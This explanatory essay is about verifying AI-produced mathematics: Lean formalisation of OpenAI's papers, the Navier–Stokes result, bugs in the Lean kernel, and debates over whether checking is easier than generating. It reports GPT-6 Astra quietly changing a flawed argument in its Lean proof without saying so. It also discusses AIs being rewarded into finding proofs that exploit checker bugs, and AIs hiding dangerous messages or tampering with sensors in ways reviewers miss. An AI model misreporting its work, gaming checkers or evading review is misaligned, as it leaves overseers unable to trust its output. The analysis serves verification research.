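These figures differ partly because some count papers while others count theorems or results, and several papers in a family may share a theorem. OpenAI also said it would keep adding Lean proofs, so counts made on different days may differ. It is safest to say that somewhat under half of the manuscripts had any Lean code.

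Lean code also didn't guarantee that the main theorem had been checked. Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard suspects it released the collection before it had finished all the Lean versions.

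That leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. If each belonged to a different paper, they would cover about 35% of the manuscripts. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet worked through his four questions for many of these theorems, although he had no reason to expect the code to fail.

Within a day or so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. Fakti.bg repeats OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

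None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake equally likely to occur in any paper had a better than even chance of occurring in one without it. A stronger reason to trust the checked theorems is that a correctly working Lean kernel rejects a proof that contains a sign error.

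Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have spared reviewers some effort, but they still wouldn't have known which results to care about. Buzzard looked at 30 papers in his own area, number theory, and told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant and only one had been verified in Lean.

### The right theorem with a different proof

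OpenAI had published a paper as well as Lean code a month earlier, when it announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed this result but had learned little from the 166-page paper. Publishing both does not by itself show that the code checked the argument in the paper.

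*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a computer check can confirm a claim even when the argument given for it is wrong. The paper begins with a small example, in which a student says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The claim is true, but the two expressions are not equal. When *x* is 0, the original equals 1 and the student's version equals −1. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the student's argument into the proof checker Lean. The model produced a valid proof, but it did so by using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so.

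This happens because people usually have the AI start with the written argument, try a version in Lean and revise that version until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, without access to the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

The researchers found two places where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code disagree. In one lemma, the paper claims to bound a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. In the other, the paper bounds the effect of pressure by the size of the difference between two fluid flows. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from point to point, and the code proves it in a different way.

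The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to each passage and asked it to look for discrepancies, it described both, taking a little over three minutes for each. That doesn't show that it would have found them unaided, since the researchers had told it where to look and what they suspected.

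OpenAI confirmed the mismatch. It said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The finding therefore gives no reason to doubt the theorem, which the code establishes without the stronger lemma. But the code doesn't verify that lemma, so a mathematician who wanted to use it elsewhere would have to rely on the written proof.

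The paper also makes the theoretical claim that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Its example is a textbook with a long list of polynomial equations, each involving a number *n* and several unknowns. For one of these equations, the textbook defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and includes the identity (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

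The remark is ordinary school algebra, as long as *N* exists. But the equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0, for example, has a solution for every *n* (*x* = *n*, *y* = 0), so there is no smallest *n* without one. For this equation, *N* doesn't exist and the textbook's remark about *r* is meaningless. However, Lean's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes *N* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra. As with the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem, the code has a meaning that the author didn't intend.

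A translator that never made this mistake would have to determine whether *N* exists for any given equation on the list. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always do this if the equations may have nine or more unknowns. They show that the task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

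To see why it is harder, imagine a machine that could instantly tell whether any single equation has a solution. Someone could use it to try *n* = 0, then 1, then 2, and would eventually find *N* if it existed, but would otherwise search forever without learning that it didn't. The researchers add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition to get ever harder problems, which is why they describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

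The theorem is less worrying in practice than that summary suggests. It rules out a translator that answers for every text and is never wrong. It still allows a cautious translator that stops unless it can prove that *N* exists, although such a translator would reject some texts that make sense. Human mathematicians have no general method for these equations either, and a good referee would ask the textbook's author to show that *N* exists. The theorem also doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary papers.

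Practical experience is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, but Lean users soon disputed this. One examined a book in which Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

Taylor, however, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that an AI had formalised his research papers correctly. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have now done the same with theirs. They had an advantage over most reviewers because they had written the papers and knew exactly what each theorem was supposed to state.

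### Bugs in the checker

All of this assumes that the kernel works. In 2026, people found several soundness bugs in Lean, faults that let the proof checker accept something false.

A bug in Lean's kernel came to light through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, which had no declared gaps but exploited the bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Riemann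 Hypothesis.

The bug worked even against people who used comparator (Lean release notes, 2026). The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different one that nanoda's developers had only just fixed. Earlier that month, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less serious because it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel and didn't affect people who used comparator as recommended.

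Independent checkers still help a great deal. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about one false proof in a million.

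That calculation works for accidental errors but not for a proof designed to fool both checkers. Rewarding an AI whenever Lean accepts its proof may lead it to find such proofs, even if nobody intended it to. The AI would then resemble the program that beat KataGo by searching for a weakness that years of ordinary play had not revealed. Adding a third checker, or one that has been proved sound, makes it much harder to find a proof that fools them all.

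The same kind of search can also make Lean safer. Its September release fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI, according to its release notes (2026). By the time Alpöge released his proof in November, the known bugs had fixes, and reviewers could run several other checkers. Anyone who doubts the result because of possible checker bugs would have to suppose that his code exploits an unknown fault in every checker.

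### Checks outside mathematics

Lean, which was first built to verify software, can prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. That would be a much stronger check than the tests programmers ran in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where many people missed that the code ignored refunds. If the specification required refunds to be subtracted, no valid proof could exist for the faulty program. But if whoever wrote the specification had also forgotten refunds, the faulty program could pass. Someone still has to check that the specification matches what people meant.

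A computer check would help less with the proposal about compound K. Experts could try to write the argument in Lean, with each biological claim as an assumption. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it would list them all. The list might be surprisingly useful, because it would have to include the claim that K gets from the blood into the retina, which neither specialist thought to question. But most medical arguments are hard to write this way, because their steps are only probable and depend on judgement about messy evidence. Lean would also accept the claim about the retina as an assumption whether or not it was true.

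## What can experts misread in a result they know to be correct?

NPR reported that two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, few mathematicians thought it was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled. But mathematicians still disagreed about what the result showed, how the proof worked and where its ideas came from, none of which Lean can settle.

### How a fluid could reach infinite speed

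The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous stuff and not as separate molecules. Engineers use them to forecast weather, design aircraft and study blood flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (how thick it is) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the pressure, friction and outside force that cause it.

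Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* describes how a moving fluid gathers energy into ever smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads the energy out again. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, but nobody could show whether it stays smooth forever. If friction is too weak to stop the energy from concentrating, the speed given by the equations becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so the equations would stop describing fluids at that point.

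OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and blows up. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and spins faster as it shrinks. Its length shrinks slightly more slowly than its width, so it comes to look like a strand of spaghetti.

The speed can become infinite without infinite energy because the fast region, or core, keeps shrinking. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), the core becomes about ten times narrower, shorter and faster each time the time left before blow-up falls by a factor of 100. Its volume falls by a factor of 1,000 and its energy per unit volume rises by a factor of 100, so its total energy falls by a factor of about ten.

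### What the outside force does

Anyone who is free to choose the force can produce a solution of the Navier-Stokes equations by picking a flow, putting it into the equations and defining the force as whatever is left over. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, explain that OpenAI's force is a leftover of this kind. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, with no jumps or kinks.

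A simpler equation shows the difficulty. Suppose an object's speed is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time 1. Its acceleration is 1/(1 − *t*)². If only an outside force accelerates the object, that force must become infinite too, so the infinite speed is no surprise. But if the object's own motion accelerates it by the square of its speed, which is also 1/(1 − *t*)², it reaches infinite speed with no outside force. In OpenAI's flow, the acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

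The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem allows an outside force. It offers four statements to prove, labelled A to D. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI proved C and D.

Someone who hears that the Navier–Stokes problem has been solved could easily conclude that a fluid can blow up with no external force. OpenAI's theorem doesn't show that. It leaves open the possibility that a fluid blows up only when a suitable force acts on it.

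Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts care about the version of the problem without an outside force, because they want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told him that "the Clay Problem is settled" but that the main problem is not. Diego Córdoba, who has worked on the version with a force for years, replied that every known fluid is under some outside force. That is true, but gravity pulls on a whole tank of water in much the same way, whereas OpenAI's force has to fit one particular vortex in fine detail.

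### Could the force be switched off?

Constantin and colleagues prove that, for a flow like OpenAI's, the force can't just stir the fluid and then be removed before the blow-up.

The argument depends on the difference between smooth functions and analytic ones. A smooth function can be zero in one region and gently rise in the next. But an analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere, and a force of zero counts as analytic.

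If the force were analytic, the flow would also be analytic at every moment before the blow-up, by an older theorem. The core of OpenAI's vortex is exactly symmetrical about its axis, and in an analytic flow that symmetry must extend to the fluid around the core. Constantin and colleagues prove that a flow with this symmetry and growth rates like OpenAI's never reaches infinite speed. The blow-up therefore needs a force that isn't analytic and that doesn't vanish near the point where the speed becomes infinite.

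Howlett wrote that this showed OpenAI's method could never solve the full problem without "some completely new idea". But the theorem covers only flows with an exactly symmetrical core and particular growth rates, so a variant that lacked either feature might still work without a force. A mathematician who relied on the press summary might have given up on more approaches than the theorem rules out. Constantin and colleagues also say they haven't verified OpenAI's proof.

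Two months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge and New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster claimed a blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. It is, if correct, because zero counts as a smooth force, so the same flow would also satisfy the official version that allows a force.

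Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the strategy is broadly clear and that experts had expected it to work. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that the equations have an exact solution close to the approximate one. This works only if the approximation is accurate enough, so the proof also needs guaranteed limits on the computer's errors.

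In late November, a numerical certificate that the proof depends on had still not been released, Hindustan Times reported, citing the project's online repository. Nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement expressed the real problem.

| | OpenAI, September 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside force | smooth, built for this flow | none |
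| Written proof | 166 pages, hard to follow | 79 pages, with a clear strategy but in need of a proper write-up |
| Computer check | Lean code compiles | Lean code published, numerical certificate not yet released |

Experts could therefore follow the plan of the November proof before they could fully check it. With OpenAI's proof, the check came first.

### A proof that took a different route

On the day OpenAI announced its result, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the AI had used an approach called "forcing", which Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had just used the same approach on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Quanta Magazine traces forcing to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which did not use the computer calculations that most others in the field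 relied on.

In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) explains how the Spanish mathematicians' method works. They start with a well-behaved flow and add a small, finely rippled correction that emerges shortly before the planned blow-up. They choose ripples that the existing flow almost sustains, so the ripples change the flow noticeably but hardly change the force. They then repeat this with finer and finer ripples. After infinitely many rounds, the ripples add up to a blow-up, while the force is still smooth.

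Lei and Ren's account of OpenAI's proof is different. It starts with a shrinking vortex whose speed already becomes infinite. The vortex doesn't quite satisfy the equations, because it leaves an unbalanced stress in a ring around the core. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, cancel that stress with rapidly oscillating pulses. The velocity of a back-and-forth motion averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on the square of the velocity, which doesn't average to zero. The pulses can therefore give the surrounding fluid a steady push. Further corrections reduce the remaining error to a smooth force.

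Both proofs add fine oscillations to a flow, which may be why people thought they used the same method. But in the Spanish method the oscillations create the blow-up, while in OpenAI's proof they repair a flow that already blows up.

By October several groups of experts had reached a similar view. They thought the proof didn't follow the "Spanish route", according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site citing *Scientific American*. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora thought the similarities might be mostly superficial and that OpenAI might have published the proof before understanding it.

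That last charge is plausible but hard to establish. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't credit the Spanish method and says its proofs "differ significantly" from those of Alpöge and Buckmaster. The company's researchers may also have understood each step of the proof without seeing how it related to other people's work. Specialists can take weeks to work out such relationships.

The mistake matters because people choose what to study next based on what they think worked. A mathematician who credits the Spanish method with the Navier–Stokes result will try it on similar equations. If the vortex and its pulses were responsible instead, she may spend years on the wrong idea. A company made the same kind of mistake when it misread the trial of compound K and developed a stronger channel blocker.

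People can also misread how the AI found the proof, for instance by giving too much credit to the many copies of the model that worked on it. OpenAI says that about 10,000 of these copies, or agents, worked at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. Its researchers collected the most useful insights from different groups of agents and passed them on. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the agents' collaboration accounted for less than 10% of the success, according to IT之家, and gave more weight to the model itself. Nobody has tested his guess, because repeating the work with different numbers of agents would be very expensive. NPR estimated that the successful attempt alone cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

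### Is a proof worth much if nobody understands it?

Soon after the announcement, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". Two weeks later, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

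William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, argued in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do so. Early in his career he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject. Thurston concluded that he had given them answers when they also wanted understanding, and in his later work he put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

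Tao takes a similar view, and calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal". In an interview reported by Metz (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, he compared AI to a machine that lifts weights for you at the gym. Mathematicians learn from the effort of solving a problem, so they may lose that benefit if a machine solves it for them.

This worry is strongest when a result confirms what most experts expected. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that experts widely expected a blow-up with a smooth force to be possible. They learned little from having this confirmed, and hoped to learn much more from understanding why it is true.

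Mathematicians can often use a theorem without understanding its proof. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) did this within weeks in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*. They took an arbitrary smooth flow, made the fluid still in one small region and placed a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blow-up flow there. Because the two flows never touch, they don't disturb each other, and the combined flow blows up. For this step, they needed to know that OpenAI's flow stays within a limited region, but not how its vortex works.

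Their result also bears on the complaint that OpenAI's force is contrived. For a fluid that starts at rest, they prove that there are forces that cause blow-up as close as you like to any smooth force, under some measures of distance that give little weight to fine detail. The claim fails under stricter measures. So forces that cause blow-up aren't isolated cases, but this doesn't mean that one would ever act on a real fluid.

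People can also interpret a certified proof. Lei and Ren describe their two papers as a readable account of OpenAI's proof and claim no original mathematical contribution. The first paper covers only the construction of the vortex but is already longer than OpenAI's whole manuscript. It also contains a new, simpler model that explains how the core works. Their work resembles that of the human interpreters in Chiang's story.

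However, mathematicians generally said it would take years just to digest the collection of results that OpenAI released in October, according to IT之家. Some specialists also remain cautious about the Navier–Stokes result. In November, Zhang (2026) still wrote "if its result is true" in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, and inferred that the blow-up must depend on a very delicate mechanism.

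Mathematicians disagree about whether authors should release a proof before they can explain it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released his Riemann proof without fully understanding it, Hindustan Times reported. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release, though he also teaches his students that understanding is the goal. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library that holds every possible book. Alpöge hadn't written the book in the usual sense, but finding it meant others could start to read it.

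Calegari has the better argument when the author has a reliable certificate and is open about what he doesn't understand. Waiting would have kept other experts from helping. Calegari's argument is much weaker for a proof without a certificate, because readers would have to find the proof's errors as well as its ideas.

### How can experts tell whether a result is new?

Experts can also mistake a correct result for a new one. Kevin Weil did this in an October 2025 post about solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 had found in published papers. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the post also claimed progress on 11 other problems. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing and that Weil deleted the post.

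Experts can easily mistake a known result for a new one, because the easiest problems for an AI to "solve" when it can search the literature are those somebody has already solved. In the project that tried 700 conjectures from Thomas Bloom's list, eight of the 13 problems addressed had already been solved.

Suppose each further AI solution has the same 8-in-13 chance of being old, and a careful search finds an earlier solution 80% of the time when one exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the solution is old falls from about 62% to about 24%.

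In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry that Erdős posed in 1946. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, put his name to a paper that verified the disproof, according to Mentat. A mathematician who had concluded from the earlier episode that OpenAI's Erdős solutions came from old papers would have wrongly dismissed this one.

Searching published papers can't settle every dispute about whether a result is new. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

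Both accounts could be accurate. A laboratory can know about an enzyme system for years before anyone publishes it, so the system could still be new to almost every other scientist. Claude could also have added something to what the group told it. To find out, someone would need to compare the group's dated laboratory records with its full conversations with Claude and see which claims first appeared in Claude's replies. An expert who knows only that the enzymes work as described can't tell how much Claude contributed to the discovery.

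OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. The company says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Buckmaster told NPR he believes that someone, or perhaps the agents themselves, had learned which approach the pair was using. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. The company first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Two days after the announcement, it said an investigation had shown that the prompts Buckmaster entered in its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the work, IT之家 reported.

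Lean can't show who had the idea for a proof, because it checks only whether the proof is valid. The experts' later view of the proof's method gives some indirect evidence. If OpenAI's proof works differently from the Spanish method, its model is less likely to have copied the pair's argument. But even a rumour can help, because people who hear it learn that a problem may be within reach. OpenAI says the rumours inspired its effort.

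### What follows from a result in practice?

An expert who understands a theorem may still misjudge what it means for everyone else. Metz wrote that the Navier–Stokes breakdown would imply, at least in theory, that water could spontaneously explode, but added that mathematicians and physicists don't believe this could really happen. The mathematics magazine Plus reassured its readers that the result posed no danger to planes. The theorem shows that treating a fluid as continuous can fail under a very particular force. Engineers trust the equations for aircraft because they have compared the equations' predictions with real flows, and the theorem doesn't change those comparisons.

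The consequences can be much harder to judge. In October 2026 a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a type of puzzle in which you set *n* switches on or off to meet a list of conditions. Each condition involves up to three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Many planning and circuit design problems can take this form.

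Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists know faster methods, but the number of steps still grows exponentially in the hardest cases. The hypothesis is that there is some number *c* greater than zero such that no method can solve every puzzle in fewer than about 2^(*cn*) steps. To disprove it, someone would have to show that a method this fast exists for every *c* above zero, however small.

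Even if the disproof is correct, its practical value depends on how fast the new methods are. Imagine a puzzle with 1,000 switches and a computer that takes a billion steps per second. Either of these invented methods would disprove the hypothesis:

| Number of steps | Steps for 1,000 switches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power *n*/log₂ *n* | about 2¹⁰⁰ | about 50 trillion years |
| 2 to the power √*n* | about 2³² | a few seconds |

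The first method would be an enormous advance in theory but useless for this puzzle, while the second could change whole industries. A disproof might also show that faster methods exist without making them easy to write down, or the methods might require so much extra work that they would be slower than existing ones on any puzzle people care about.

A disproof would not necessarily break the encryption that protects internet traffic, though someone might fear that it would. Much of that encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Mathematicians have long known ways to do this in fewer than exponentially many steps, so people use numbers large enough to stay safe. A faster method for 3-SAT might eventually threaten some codes, but nobody could tell whether it would just from knowing that there was a disproof.

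The hypothesis also matters because computer scientists have proved many theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then no fast method exists for this problem". Those theorems would still be correct if the hypothesis were false, but they would no longer be a reason to stop looking for fast methods.

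## Is checking an answer easier than finding it?

A 3-SAT puzzle with 1,000 switches might take a computer longer than the age of the universe to solve, but the computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly. Optimists about judging AI output hope that research works the same way, so that an expert who could never have produced a result might still be able to tell whether it is right.

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as a small example from arithmetic shows. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, you can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. You succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If someone tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

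The gap grows quickly with larger numbers. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains. If research were like this, AI's unreliability would hardly matter, because people could discard the wrong answers and keep the right ones.

### Problems that come with a short proof

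Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, the answer to "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and 83 is the proof. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

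P is the class of NP questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that some NP questions lie outside P, which would mean that their answers are easier to check than to find. A clever method can sometimes remove the need for a search. For example, 8,051 can be factored by writing it as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

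The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw too broad a conclusion from the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so we can't infer from the conjecture how many research questions share this property.

Even for problems in NP, only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short proof. A 3-SAT puzzle can be shown to have a solution by giving one, but no known method gives a short proof for every puzzle that has none. Claims about safety often resemble the claim that a puzzle has no solution. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden, dangerous message. A reviewer could prove that the plan was bad by finding such a message, but couldn't prove that it was safe just by failing to find one.

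Wentworth's example is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can check whether a given program will stop.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to deal with every program anyone might write. Several commenters replied that a checker could send back any program without a clear proof that it stops. Kevin Buzzard did something similar when he refused to read an AI's argument until someone had put it into Lean. But sending back unclear work doesn't protect a reviewer from work that seems clear and is wrong, which is what an adversary would look for.

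### Christiano's case from experience

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, bases his optimism on how research works in practice. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. This claim is one of 27 disagreements that he says he mostly states without argument.

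The discussion under Wentworth's post contains some of the missing argument. One side argued that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The other side replied that reviewers find their job easy only because they don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The first side answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that rule either.

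Reviewing may be easier than writing at any given standard, but ordinary reviewing may still fall far short of the standard needed when one missed flaw would be disastrous. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the silent defects survived review, even though the programs were short.

Christiano warns that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people wouldn't recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time. He doesn't claim that a person could always tell whether a far more capable AI's plan was safe by reading it. He hopes that, well before AI systems become catastrophically dangerous, they will help with research by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He also expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments.

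AI could make checking easier by pointing out what to check. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs. People often miss such bugs, but find it much easier to confirm one that another AI has pointed out. However, confirming these bugs doesn't show that there are no others.

### Yudkowsky's case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks checking fails where it matters most. His essay *AGI Ruin*, which Christiano was responding to, concerns what he calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

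He argues that people can't perform such an act today, so an AI's plan for one would have to rely on facts they don't know. Without those facts, they couldn't work out everything the plan would do. If they could fully understand the plan's effects in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field, and so too weak for the task. He concludes that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable" in a way that would make it safe to use.

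In a related passage, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they don't know.

But people can often check a claim that depends on something they didn't know. If someone tells you that 83 divides 8,051, you can confirm it by doing the division. The medieval reader could build the air conditioner and feel the cold air, though that wouldn't show whether the machine was safe to run for 30 years. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for claims about all the consequences of an action than for claims that one test can settle.

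The Riemann Hypothesis proof was a significant output that people could check, but it doesn't refute him, because it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Christiano answers him more directly by arguing that no single act has to be pivotal. AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research or a convincing demonstration of the risk. If Christiano is right, people could check much of that work piece by piece. But their success at checking smaller things would be much less reassuring if only one huge, irreversible action would be enough.

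### Easier is not the same as easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tests Christiano's view against the things in his own house. He thinks that if he researched almost any of them in depth, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, he would find flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the product, so its maker had little reason to fix them. The discussion of his post gives the example of a chair, desk and screen that put your neck at an awkward angle. You adjust without thinking, and your neck starts to hurt only later.

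Wentworth expects the same problem when people hand AI safety research to AI. They won't know which properties to look for, so the work will have important flaws that are hard to notice.

One commenter objected that this shows only that checking is hard, since a buyer who can't tell that a chair will hurt his neck would probably build a worse chair himself. The response was that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to cause a disaster if people's survival depends on it.

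If checking an answer is easier than finding it, that is a good reason to let someone else find it, but it doesn't show that their answer is safe to use. Suppose a team would need ten years to design a safe AI system but only one year to review a design produced by an AI. Half of the AI's designs have a fatal flaw. If the team approves every sound design and 20% of the flawed ones, one in six approved designs will have a fatal flaw. The review saves nine years, but it is too unreliable to justify building a system that could kill people.

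### How length defeats checking

A long argument can be hard to check even if every step is easy. If a reviewer judges each of 1,000 independent steps correctly 99.9% of the time, she has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of judging them all correctly.

When an expert checks an argument step by step, some of her mistakes will be objections to sound steps, which the author can answer. She accepts a wrong argument only if she approves a faulty step, and a 99.9% success rate at judging steps is weak evidence of how often she does that. If one step in 1,000 is faulty, someone who approves every step without reading it will also be right 99.9% of the time.

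It is more useful to ask how many errors remain after review. Suppose an author gets one step in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors. On average, one step in 10,000 will then contain an error the reviewer missed.

| Steps in the argument | Chance that no fault survives review |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |

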